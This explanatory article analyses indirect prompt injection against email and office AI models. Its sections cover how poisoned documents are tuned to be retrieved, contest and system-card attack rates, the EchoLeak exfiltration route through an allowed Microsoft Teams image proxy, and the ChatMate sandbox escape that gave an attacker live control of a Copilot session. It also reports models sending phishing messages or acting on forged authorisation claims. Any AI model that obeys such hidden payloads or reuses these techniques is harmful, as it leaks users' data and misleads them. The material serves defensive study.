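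The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, each represented as a list of numbers, it is (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖). The top is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vector lengths. The score ranges from −1 to 1. For example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) each have length 5, so they score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (4, 3) and (−3, 4) score 0. The calculation is the same for real lists, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

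Suppose Dana asks, "How do the packaging supplier's new prices compare with last year's?" The assistant puts the five highest-scoring passages into its context. The scores are invented for this example.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New quotation, price list (attacker) | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | Last year's quotation, price list | 0.84 | Yes |
| 3 | Dana's email about last year's negotiation | 0.79 | Yes |
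| 4 | New quotation, terms with the payload (attacker) | 0.74 | Yes |
| 5 | The real supplier's notice about paper costs | 0.71 | Yes |
| 6 | Minutes of a budget meeting | 0.68 | No |
| 212 | Mass-mailed newsletter with a payload | 0.21 | No |

The quotation ranks well because it is about what Dana asked. It names the supplier, the goods and the prices, as any genuine quotation would. The newsletter is written for ten thousand strangers, so it doesn't match any one person's question especially closely.

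The payload ranks only fourth, however. If Dana had two more emails about the negotiation that each scored 0.75, it would drop to sixth and miss the top five. The attacker's price list would still rank first, so she would get false prices without any injection. If she asked instead which suppliers had delivered late, the top five might include nothing from the quotation.

An attacker who knows Dana's work can better guess which subjects she will ask about, but those are probably the ones on which she already has the most documents, all of which compete with the attacker's document. It would have little competition on a subject new to her mailbox, but she has less reason to ask about one.

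### How often a search finds the payload

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, objected that most earlier tests of indirect injection skipped this step. A typical test put the payload in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. The researchers used 11 public document collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 questions, added one malicious text per question, and checked whether that text appeared in the first five results.

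An untuned payload never appeared in the top five results. Tuning the text to match the question put it there almost every time in seven of the collections, and usually more than 80 per cent of the time in harder ones. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question. All eight embedding models the researchers tested were vulnerable, including commercial ones.

Competition from genuine documents made a visible difference to the attack's success, but the size of the collection did not. The researchers measured competition by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document, which the malicious text had to beat. In the largest collection, this score averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and could be as high as 0.82 when it failed. In a medical collection where the score averaged about 0.64, the attack never failed.

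These results assume that the attacker knows the question. He doesn't need the exact words, since rewording it lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10 per cent in most collections, but he does need to know what the user will ask for. He also needs a good idea of which embedding model the product uses. Text tuned on one small open model reached the top five only 10 per cent of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Text tuned on OpenAI's model did much better with other models, reaching the top five 74 per cent of the time on average.

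An outsider attacking a commercial assistant may not know what the target will ask or how the assistant's search works. Ravia wrote that studying a target and guessing her likely questions gave a "relatively poor retrieval rate", since a single email is close to only a few of the questions she might ask. His team also didn't know how Copilot's search worked. The two results are compatible because Chang and colleagues started with the information that Ravia's attacker would have to guess.

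Their objection to earlier tests also applies to only one of the four triggers. Asking about the latest email is an artificial test of search, but people do ask for their recent mail and upcoming meetings. The product selects those items by date and may not use similarity at all.

Chang and colleagues also tried a complete attack on a mailbox from the public archive of emails from the former energy company Enron. They had a language model write ten questions that the mailbox's owner might often ask, and planted one malicious email for each. The tuned emails were in the top five search results almost every time, even though the assistants often reworded a question before searching. In one version, where several AI agents handled the request together, the attack stole the user's private login keys in up to 80 per cent of trials. Chang and colleagues describe this as "zero user interaction",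 although it started when a user asked for a summary.

Payloads that reached the assistant's context did not always work. With the tuned emails, a single assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the answer the attacker wanted in only 2 per cent of trials, but sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92 per cent. These results are better evidence that an assistant can read a payload without obeying it than of how current models behave.

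A much larger set of attempts shows the same gap. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analyses entries to LLMail-Inject, a public contest to trick an email assistant into misusing its tools. In the first phase, the assistant retrieved 97.74 per cent of 370,724 entries, but only 0.814 per cent achieved the full attack. In the second, it retrieved 99.88 per cent of 90,916, and 0.337 per cent succeeded. Contestants could adapt their emails to the contest's assistant, so the retrieval rates are a poor guide to what would happen in Dana's mailbox. But the results show that almost all attacks can fail even when the assistant retrieves nearly every poisoned email.

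### Where this step fails

The spam filter is the first point where an attack can fail, but it protects the assistant only if the assistant ignores mail marked as spam, as Shortwave did. Employers can check whether the assistant they use searches the junk folder, and makers can exclude that folder by default. This is easy to do, but it offers only weak protection against a single carefully written email from an address with no bad history.

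The payload may also disappear when the product converts a file into text. A converter that skips comments, for example, will drop anything in them. The product's maker can also deliberately discard text that a person looking at the page couldn't see. That would remove the mismatch between what Dana sees and what the model receives, but a payload in plain type would remain. It could also discard useful material, such as the image descriptions that blind readers rely on.

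Length limits work less predictably. Chang and colleagues tested one embedding model that accepts at most 512 tokens, which is about a third of a PDF page or less by Anthropic's estimate. A product with such a model has to cut longer text or split it into passages. Cutting is not a reliable defence, because it might remove the clause Dana needs instead of the payload. Splitting is more useful, because the product can then give the language model the price list without the terms when the question is only about prices.

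Chang and colleagues did not test their attack on search products that combine similarity with keyword matching, or that use a second model to reorder the results. Either method might push a tuned text down the ranking, and a product's maker could check whether it does by running the same test.

Some items expire quickly, because last week's meeting is no longer an upcoming event and a summary of overnight mail covers only one night. The quotation can remain useful to the attacker much longer, but any delay before the assistant reads it also gives the defender time. If a colleague reports a similar email on Tuesday and Dana doesn't ask about prices until Friday, her employer has three days to remove her copy, which must be deleted from both the mailbox and the assistant's search index. An assistant that processes mail on arrival leaves no such interval, which is a good reason to let the filters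 finish their checks first.

Finally, Dana may never ask the assistant for help, because she reads the PDF herself, hands the work to a colleague or chooses another supplier before the quotation arrives. The failed attack then leaves no trace in the assistant's records. An employer that finds one payload should therefore search for others from the same sender, including in the mailboxes of people who have noticed nothing wrong.

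## When the model follows the hidden text

If the search puts the attacker's whole quotation into the context, including the payload, the attack depends on whether the model follows the instructions in the payload or treats them as more text from the supplier.

Companies train language models to do what users ask and to give less weight to requests in files. These aims conflict whenever a user wants the model to follow instructions in a file.

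### A form that says "reply by Friday"

A supplier sends Dana a form that says "reply by Friday". If she asks her assistant what the form is about, it should mention the deadline but not act on it. If she asks it to complete and return the form, it should treat Friday as its own deadline. The form is the same in both cases, so the assistant should decide how to treat the deadline based only on her request.

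The form may also give an address for its return. The assistant should use that address if the form is genuine, but a forged form can introduce the attacker's address with the same wording. A ban on following instructions in files would defeat the forgery, but the assistant would also miss the deadline on a genuine form and not know where to send it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this kind of judgement on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause. One version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other made an ordinary request or sometimes mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. Two classifiers designed to detect injections could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Neither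 version looks like an attack, and the classifiers had no information about what the user had allowed.

The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, along with a user's request that only allowed it to read, so it should never have sent a reply. It sent one in 54.0 per cent of cases when the email falsely claimed authority and in 49.8 per cent when it didn't, so the claim made little difference. The model's main fault was that it acted on requests in the emails when the user had asked for something else. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly replied in only 0.67 per cent of 150 sampled scenarios.

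### The sixth problem

A file can also change the task without containing anything that looks like an attack. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. He prepared two versions that looked identical on the page, but one also contained text that only software could read, including a sixth problem and several requests addressed to an AI.

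Both assistants solved the five visible problems in each version. They also solved the hidden sixth problem in the altered version. Claude noted on its answer sheet that this problem was not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to an AI as content, not as instructions, but still solved the extra problem. Neither assistant repeated the line from *The Shining* requested in the hidden text, provided a requested cryptographic signature, or visibly answered a question about which model it was.

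Howard ran each version once per assistant, so the four answer sheets can't establish a failure rate, but they show a kind of failure that a test for hijacking could easily miss. The assistants refused the requests that were plainly aimed at them, while an extra algebra problem looked like part of the quiz. Dana's attacker wants the same effect from a false statement about prices, which looks like part of a quotation. In ReLeak, too, Copilot followed a request framed as routine work. But both of Howard's assistants mentioned the extra text, so a teacher who read the answer sheet would have learned that something was wrong with the file.

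### A contest against a mail assistant

Measuring how often payloads work requires many people trying to write them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest whose entries Hashmi and colleagues later analysed. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated mail assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not requested.

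The contest had four levels. In two, the simulated user asked for a summary of the last two or the last ten emails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two, the user asked about a project or a budget, so the assistant's search had to find the attacker's email. The budget level also required the assistant to copy a confidential figure from another email into the message. The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

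Participants faced one of five defences and knew which one. The simplest marked the emails so that the model could distinguish them from the user's request. The others were a commercial classifier, a second language model acting as a judge, a detector that looked for signs of a changed task in the model's internal activity, and all four combined. Participants couldn't see the assistant's answer, but after each submission they learned which stages it had passed, which is much more feedback than Dana's attacker would get.

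The organisers also recorded what the model did with the emails that a defence flagged. These are the approximate figures for the first phase:

| Stage | Submissions that escaped detection | Submissions that a defence flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Message had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Message also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

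About 24,400 submissions produced exactly the message the attacker wanted, but the defences flagged 88 per cent of them. Only the remaining 3,000, at the bottom of the middle column, were complete successes. Emails forceful enough to steer the model were also easier to detect. The model called the email tool for 19 per cent of the flagged emails but only 4 per cent of the others.

However, an overall success rate below 1 per cent is a poor guide to a persistent attacker's prospects, because it includes every failed experiment by people who lost nothing by failing. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also measured the share of teams that eventually succeeded. At the budget level, with GPT-4o-mini, 60 per cent of the teams that tried got past the classifier, 32 per cent got past the judge, and 17 per cent got past the combined defences. Across all levels, teams that beat the classifier had made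 an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and teams that beat the judge had made an average of 506, with enormous variation between teams.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody got past the combined defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which change helped most.

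They later replayed attacks from the contest on other models and counted an attack as successful if it led to any unauthorised use of the email tool, a standard easier for attackers to meet than the contest's. GPT-4o failed 58 per cent of the time, and GPT-5, set to reason at length, failed 22.8 per cent. Earlier public tests had put GPT-5's failure rate at 0.2 per cent or less. Those tests mostly used a few hundred attacks built from templates, whereas many of the contest emails read like ordinary office correspondence.

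### New attacks and second chances

Testing a new model with an old attack can make it look safer than it is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, measured this effect in an experiment first published in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an assistant running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an assistant encounters an injection while performing an ordinary task.

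The strongest of the existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks and tested them on others, so that the attacks couldn't simply be fitted to the test. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time against the same model. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

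CAISI next selected five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On a single attempt, the average success rate was 57 per cent. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, it rose to 80 per cent, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Success rates differed widely between tasks, and CAISI warned that a low rate for mass data theft could matter more than a high rate for a harmless email.

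A later competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, extended the testing to 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Attacks that worked on a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was rare. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant Dana uses therefore has reason to test attacks on the most resistant model available.

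### What the 2026 results show

When model makers release a model, they publish a system card that describes its abilities and risks. In 2026, these cards contained much lower attack success rates than the NIST tests had found, at least in some settings.

The most useful figures come from Gray Swan's test of indirect injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes them from the model card for Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic released in July. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 on one attempt 0.2 per cent of the time, and within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time. The rates for the previous version, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts, slightly below GPT-5.5's 20.8 per cent.

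Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows the model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Anthropic announced its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure that OpenAI published on 7 October, the same day as its system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026). The model resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect injections and 99.99 per cent of direct ones, so it failed about one indirect test in 35. That result would be impressive if attackers had rewritten their attacks after each failure, but much less so if they had tried each old attack only once.

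The best recent figures for Google's models come from an outside test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report from December, gives Gemini 4 Argon an attack success rate of 2.3 per cent over 15 different attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst at resisting injections, with a rate of 94.3 per cent. Gray Swan also ran this test, for a public tracker of AI risks, and developed some of the tracker's other tests with Nvidia. It does private evaluations for AI companies too, though Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over them.

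Anthropic's cards also include tests in specific settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did much worse when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Digital Applied (2026) gives the result of a later coding test of Claude Fable 5 that used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revised in response to the defence.

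| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
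| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% |

The figures in this table's last column are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 appears with both 0 per cent and 78.6 per cent, after the same number of attempts. The tests also count different things. In an adaptive test of its browser assistant, Anthropic allowed 100 attempts per environment and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. The share of environments in which any attack succeeded would be higher for the same results.

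Results may not be comparable even when tests draw on the same collection of attacks. SecAlign is a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist injections. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks on SecAlign, it used the email tool without authorisation in 32 per cent of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign on 4,300 injections from the same contest, and it sent no emails, but they had told it to summarise the mail and flag anything suspicious. Such a change in instructions can matter more than the difference between two models.

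Rates are comparable when one tester uses the same attacks, number of attempts and definition of success, as with the figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon come from tests several months apart, so they don't show which model is safer.

### From one attempt to fifteen

With a single defence, Lohn's formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For Opus 5, *p* is 0.002:

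- 15 attempts give 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0 per cent.
- 100 attempts give about 18 per cent.
- 347 attempts give slightly better than an even chance.

The measured rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, which is lower than the formula predicts even after allowing for rounding. The difference is much larger for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface. At 17.8 per cent per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent. In the NIST tests, at least one of 25 independent attempts at 57 per cent each would also almost certainly have succeeded, but the average was 80 per cent.

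The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack never works in 98 of 100 scenarios and works one time in ten in the other two. The average success rate per attempt is then 0.2 per cent, as for Opus 5. Fifteen attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in 1.6 per cent of them, and a hundred attempts in 2.0 per cent. More attempts with the same attack can't raise the figure further. The same rate per attempt is therefore consistent with either 2 or 18 per cent after a hundred attempts, and only a test with a hundred attempts would show which is closer. An attacker who writes a new attack may also break scenarios that resisted the old one.

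If Dana's assistant followed a payload 0.2 per cent of the time instead of the 10 per cent in the invented calculation, her overall risk would fall from 1.35 per cent to 0.027 per cent, or about one in 3,700. The attacker can't keep sending her quotations, but he can make most of his attempts on an account of his own. The first quotation she receives may be his five-hundredth draft, chosen because it worked on that account. In that case, the average rate for untested attacks understates her risk, by an amount that depends on how closely his account resembles hers.

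### Whether anyone can solve it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of training will remove the problem entirely from an assistant that acts on its own. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges whether it is appropriate to pass on information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms. They apply the same questions to an assistant's actions. The argument has four premises:

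1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation, such as who is asking and what the user has agreed to.
2. An assistant can verify some of these facts, but it also meets claims that it has no means of checking.
3. An attacker can make an uncheckable claim that looks exactly as it would if it were true.
4. An assistant can base its decision only on the information it has, so it must treat the true claim and the false one alike.

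Suppose an email says that the head of department has approved a refund, and the assistant can't check whether this is true. If the assistant pays with probability *q*, it makes a mistake with probability *q* when the claim is false and 1 − *q* when it is true, so the two error rates always add up to 1. To keep the attacker's success rate on such emails down to 1 per cent, the assistant would have to refuse 99 per cent of the genuine ones.

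The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on how often the second and third hold in practice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that their proof doesn't show that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist. An assistant may be able to tell the cases apart by checking a digital signature, consulting the company's records or asking Dana, though each question gives her back some of the work she wanted to hand over. The two researchers argue only that attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each method of checking covers some of them.

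A human assistant new to Dana's office, given the same email and no telephone, couldn't tell whether the approval was real either. David C. described a weakness in the way language models handle text, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe a lack of information that would defeat any reader. A model that perfectly separated commands from data would overcome the weakness David C. described, but it still couldn't tell whether the approval was real.

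In one experiment, a model wrote emails designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message when the user had only allowed it to read. The attacking model had access to the assistant's private instructions and could revise each email up to 15 times in each of three separate runs. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for unrevised emails. The 96.7 per cent figure is the paper's best known, but it doesn't quite test the argument. The best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases without further changes.

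The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The product had data showing that this message arrived inside an email from somebody else, and that the user's actual request didn't allow sending anything. That was enough information for the right decision, but the model failed to use it. The experiment is strong evidence that adaptive attacks could still defeat a leading model in the first half of 2026, but it leaves open whether better training could prevent this particular failure.

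The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. David C made a similar forecast for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that month. Neither position rules out progress, and imperfect protection is still worth having.

The best argument for training is that companies can now automate the search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models. It learned through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against opponents that also improve. Human testers can't keep up with each new model, but an automated attacker can produce new attacks as fast as a company can pay for computing, and the company can then train its next model to resist them. If attackers' skill comes from the same general abilities that make models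 useful, a company can have those abilities before attackers do and practise on a far larger scale.

Recent results offer some support. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts almost two-thirds less often against Opus 5 than against its predecessor, and Anthropic lists resistance to injection as the model's largest gain in its tests of agents. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. OpenAI also says its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, meaning that they score too well for the tests to reveal much. GPT-5's results on the contest emails suggest that a model can score well on those tests and still be vulnerable to less familiar attacks.

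Training a model to resist injections can also make it more likely to follow some of them. SecAlign was trained this way, but it did worse on the paired business emails than the Llama model it came from. When the user had only allowed reading, SecAlign replied to 88.2 per cent of the emails that claimed authority, compared with Llama's 54.0 per cent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed the model's response to the usual form of an attack without improving its judgement about who had authorised what. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar mismatch. At its release, the model was Anthropic's most robust on the outside injection test, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. These findings come from different tests, and the second isn't specifically about claims in files. But a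 targeted attacker is likely to claim authorisation, because he can find out who would normally approve Dana's payments.

More training will probably make attacks less successful when a careful reader could recognise them from the text and the user's request. When these don't contain the fact needed to recognise an attack, it has to come from elsewhere, and the user can sometimes supply it in a sentence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 100 scenarios with no attacker. A colleague's email contained one request that the assistant had authority to carry out and another that involved writing to an outsider without approval. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34 per cent of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65 per cent. When the user stated in advance that messages to outsiders needed her approval, GPT-5.4's rate fell to zero and GPT-5.2's to 12 per cent.

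## What the assistant can reach and where data can leave

Once a model follows a payload, the harm depends on what the assistant can do and whether anything stops it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, could write to outsiders without approval only because they had a tool for sending messages. These were the last two factors in the invented calculation, where Dana's assistant could act in 60 per cent of cases and nothing stopped it in half of those. The right figures depend on what the attacker wants, because an assistant must be able to do more to steal Dana's files than to mislead her about a price.

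### The lethal trifecta

In 2025, Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: it can read private data, it processes content that an outsider may have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. Theft requires all three, because an assistant with no private data has nothing worth stealing, one that reads no outside content gives the attacker nowhere to put a payload, and one with no outside communication can't send the data out.

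Dana's assistant meets the first two conditions as soon as it compares the quotations, because it reads last year's prices, which a rival supplier would like to see, alongside a PDF from a stranger. Neither condition is easy to remove, since the assistant needs access to her files to find last year's prices and has to read text from outsiders to compare the new quotation. Dana can limit the loss by attaching the two PDFs herself and using an assistant with no access to her mailbox. A successful attack could then take last year's prices but not, for example, the salary list in another folder.

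Data can still leave even if Dana's employer gives the assistant no tool for sending email, so that it only writes answers on her screen. An answer can contain a link for Dana to click, or an image that her browser loads from somebody else's server. Dana can also send the data out herself. If she asks for a draft reply to the supplier, the payload might lead the assistant to mention her budget for the year, and she might send the draft without noticing.

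Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data-security company Rubrik, applied the trifecta to assistants like Dana's at a press briefing in Tokyo in November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, he said that the same elements that make AI more useful create the risk, and that all of them are still expanding. Dana's case supports his point, because each condition corresponds to something she wants from the product.

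The trifecta tests whether theft is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. An assistant that meets every condition may still ignore 998 payloads out of 1,000. The test also covers only theft, so an employer could pass it and remain exposed to most of the other things an attacker might want.

### Harms that need no way out

The attacker who posed as Dana's supplier wanted her to believe that prices hadn't changed and that a new bank account was genuine. He needed only one item from Willison's list, outside content in the assistant's context. The assistant didn't have to reveal a secret or contact anybody.

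| Harm | Private data needed | Data leaves through the assistant | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival obtains last year's prices | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Dana believes that prices are unchanged | No | No | Her trust in the answer |
| Dana pays the attacker's account | No | No | Her failure to check the account number |
| The assistant deletes an appointment | Only the calendar entry | No | Permission to change the calendar |
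| The assistant sends phishing to her contacts | Only their addresses | Yes, but nothing secret | Permission to send email |
| The assistant saves the attacker's instruction for later | No | No | A memory that outside text can alter |

Every assistant can write an answer, so for a false summary the fourth factor in the calculation rises from 0.6 to 1. The last factor then depends almost entirely on how often Dana opens the original files. If she opens them half of the time, her risk is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 2.25 per cent, compared with 1.35 per cent before. On these figures, a false summary is the attack most likely to succeed, although it requires the least from the assistant.

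A genuine supplier could also use this payload to get Dana to sign for a 9 per cent rise without reading the terms. If her company spends $400,000 a year on packaging, the rise would cost it $36,000 a year, and the supplier could point out that the correct prices were in the PDF.

Much of the test evidence doesn't measure misleading answers. In the LLMail-Inject contest, an attack succeeded only if the assistant sent a message, so an email that only produced a false summary would have counted as a failure. Howard's quiz came closer to measuring this harm, since hidden text changed what both assistants wrote, although both also mentioned the text. A low rate of unauthorised messages therefore doesn't show that misleading answers are rare.

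Neither blocking outgoing traffic nor requiring Dana to approve every message protects her from a false summary, because the assistant doesn't send anything. Her remaining protection is to check the summary herself. If the assistant had a payment tool and could pay invoices on its own, the attacker would no longer need to deceive Dana.

### EchoLeak

An attacker stealing from a mailbox needs a way to get the data out, and the best-documented case, EchoLeak, shows how hard it can be to know whether one exists. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* dates the discovery to January 2025. Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, told Fortune that he and his colleagues had taken about three months to figure out how Copilot worked.

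The attack began with one email that anyone outside the organisation could send. Copilot read it when the recipient asked about a matching subject, so the researchers wrote a long email covering several everyday workplace topics. An attacker using this method needs to know little about the recipient.

Copilot had several protections to stop an email from leaking data. A classifier checked for injections before they reached the model, but it let this email through, which read like ordinary guidance to an employee. Copilot also removed external links and images from its answers, but the researchers found forms of both that it didn't recognise.

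The last protection was in the browser. A browser loads the images on a page without waiting for a click, and the server that hosts an image can record the full address requested. If that address contains private text, the server's owner gets the text. Microsoft therefore gave the browser a list of sites from which a Copilot page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser sent its request to the Teams service, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

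The data at risk was whatever Copilot had in its context at the time, which was less than the whole mailbox. Ravia lists the chat history, anything Copilot had retrieved from the organisation's files and messages, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. A recipient who had asked only about holiday rules would have exposed the company's documents on holidays and whatever else she had discussed in that chat. The researchers could also keep Copilot from citing the malicious email in its answer, so the victim had no obvious reason to look for it.

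Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its report in June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected, and his team knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

Ravia called the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation". He argued that an email from outside the organisation has few privileges, so it shouldn't be able to make the model use the organisation's private data unless the user has agreed. This is a useful description of the fault, but it needs refining before it can serve as a rule. Dana wants her assistant to compare the new quotation with last year's, so the new one has to affect how the assistant uses the old one. A rule that kept outside text away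 from inside data would stop the comparison as well as the theft. Dana needs a narrower rule that lets the assistant take facts from the new quotation without letting the quotation's text determine which other files the assistant opens or where it sends their contents.

### ChatMate

EchoLeak took data that happened to be in the context. ChatMate, which Lahav developed at Rubrik's research group, Rubrik Zero Labs, let the attacker request more data. Rubrik published it on 30 July 2026 and presented it at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas the following week.

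In the demonstration, a user uploaded a Word document that looked like routine business and asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to fill in the details. Text that the user couldn't see led Copilot to run code. Copilot normally runs code to do things like build a spreadsheet or draw a chart, and it does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain anything harmful. The sandbox had no internet connection, but flaws in Microsoft's cloud software let the code escape to the underlying server, which had one. From there, the code connected to the attacker.

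The attacker could then type requests into the victim's Copilot session, read the full answers and decide what to ask next. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) calls this "remote prompt execution", by analogy with attacks that run code on someone else's computer. The attacker could continue until the conversation reached its maximum number of turns. HeadTopics reports that the attacker in the demonstration asked for documents containing passwords and for a summary of private meetings, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded file.

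A payload written in advance has to specify what to look for, and research on Dana wouldn't tell the attacker what she has. With a live connection, he can ask which suppliers she is negotiating with, read the answer and then ask for the relevant offers. Reprompt, the earlier one-click attack, worked in a similar way, since the attacker's server could base each instruction on the previous result. Rubrik acknowledges the resemblance, but ChatMate began with a document rather than a link, a person controlled it and saw complete answers, and it had to break out of the sandbox to get a connection.

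Rubrik's two descriptions of how much was exposed don't quite agree, and the narrower one, in its technical report, has better support. Joe Hladik, who leads the research group, said in a Rubrik-sponsored broadcast reported in SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) that the escape gave "basically free access" to files a customer stored with Microsoft. The technical report describes a session that used the victim's own identity and permissions, and adds that the researchers could not reach other people's Copilot sessions from inside the sandbox.

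The attack was not easy to develop. It combined flaws in several parts of Microsoft's cloud, and Lahav got stuck and put the project aside for about a month. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), Rubrik's summary for a general audience, calls the attack "relatively easy to do", but that description fits somebody who already has the finished attack and only needs a victim to upload a file.

Rubrik reported the flaws to Microsoft on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed one on 19 March and the escape to the server in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 reward. Rubrik recorded its demonstration after the repair, so the recording simulates the connection to the attacker, although Rubrik says everything else in it is real. The recording alone can't prove that the whole attack worked. Microsoft's reward and the severity score of 8.8 out of 10 are better evidence that the escape was genuine. Rubrik's accounts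 mention no victims.

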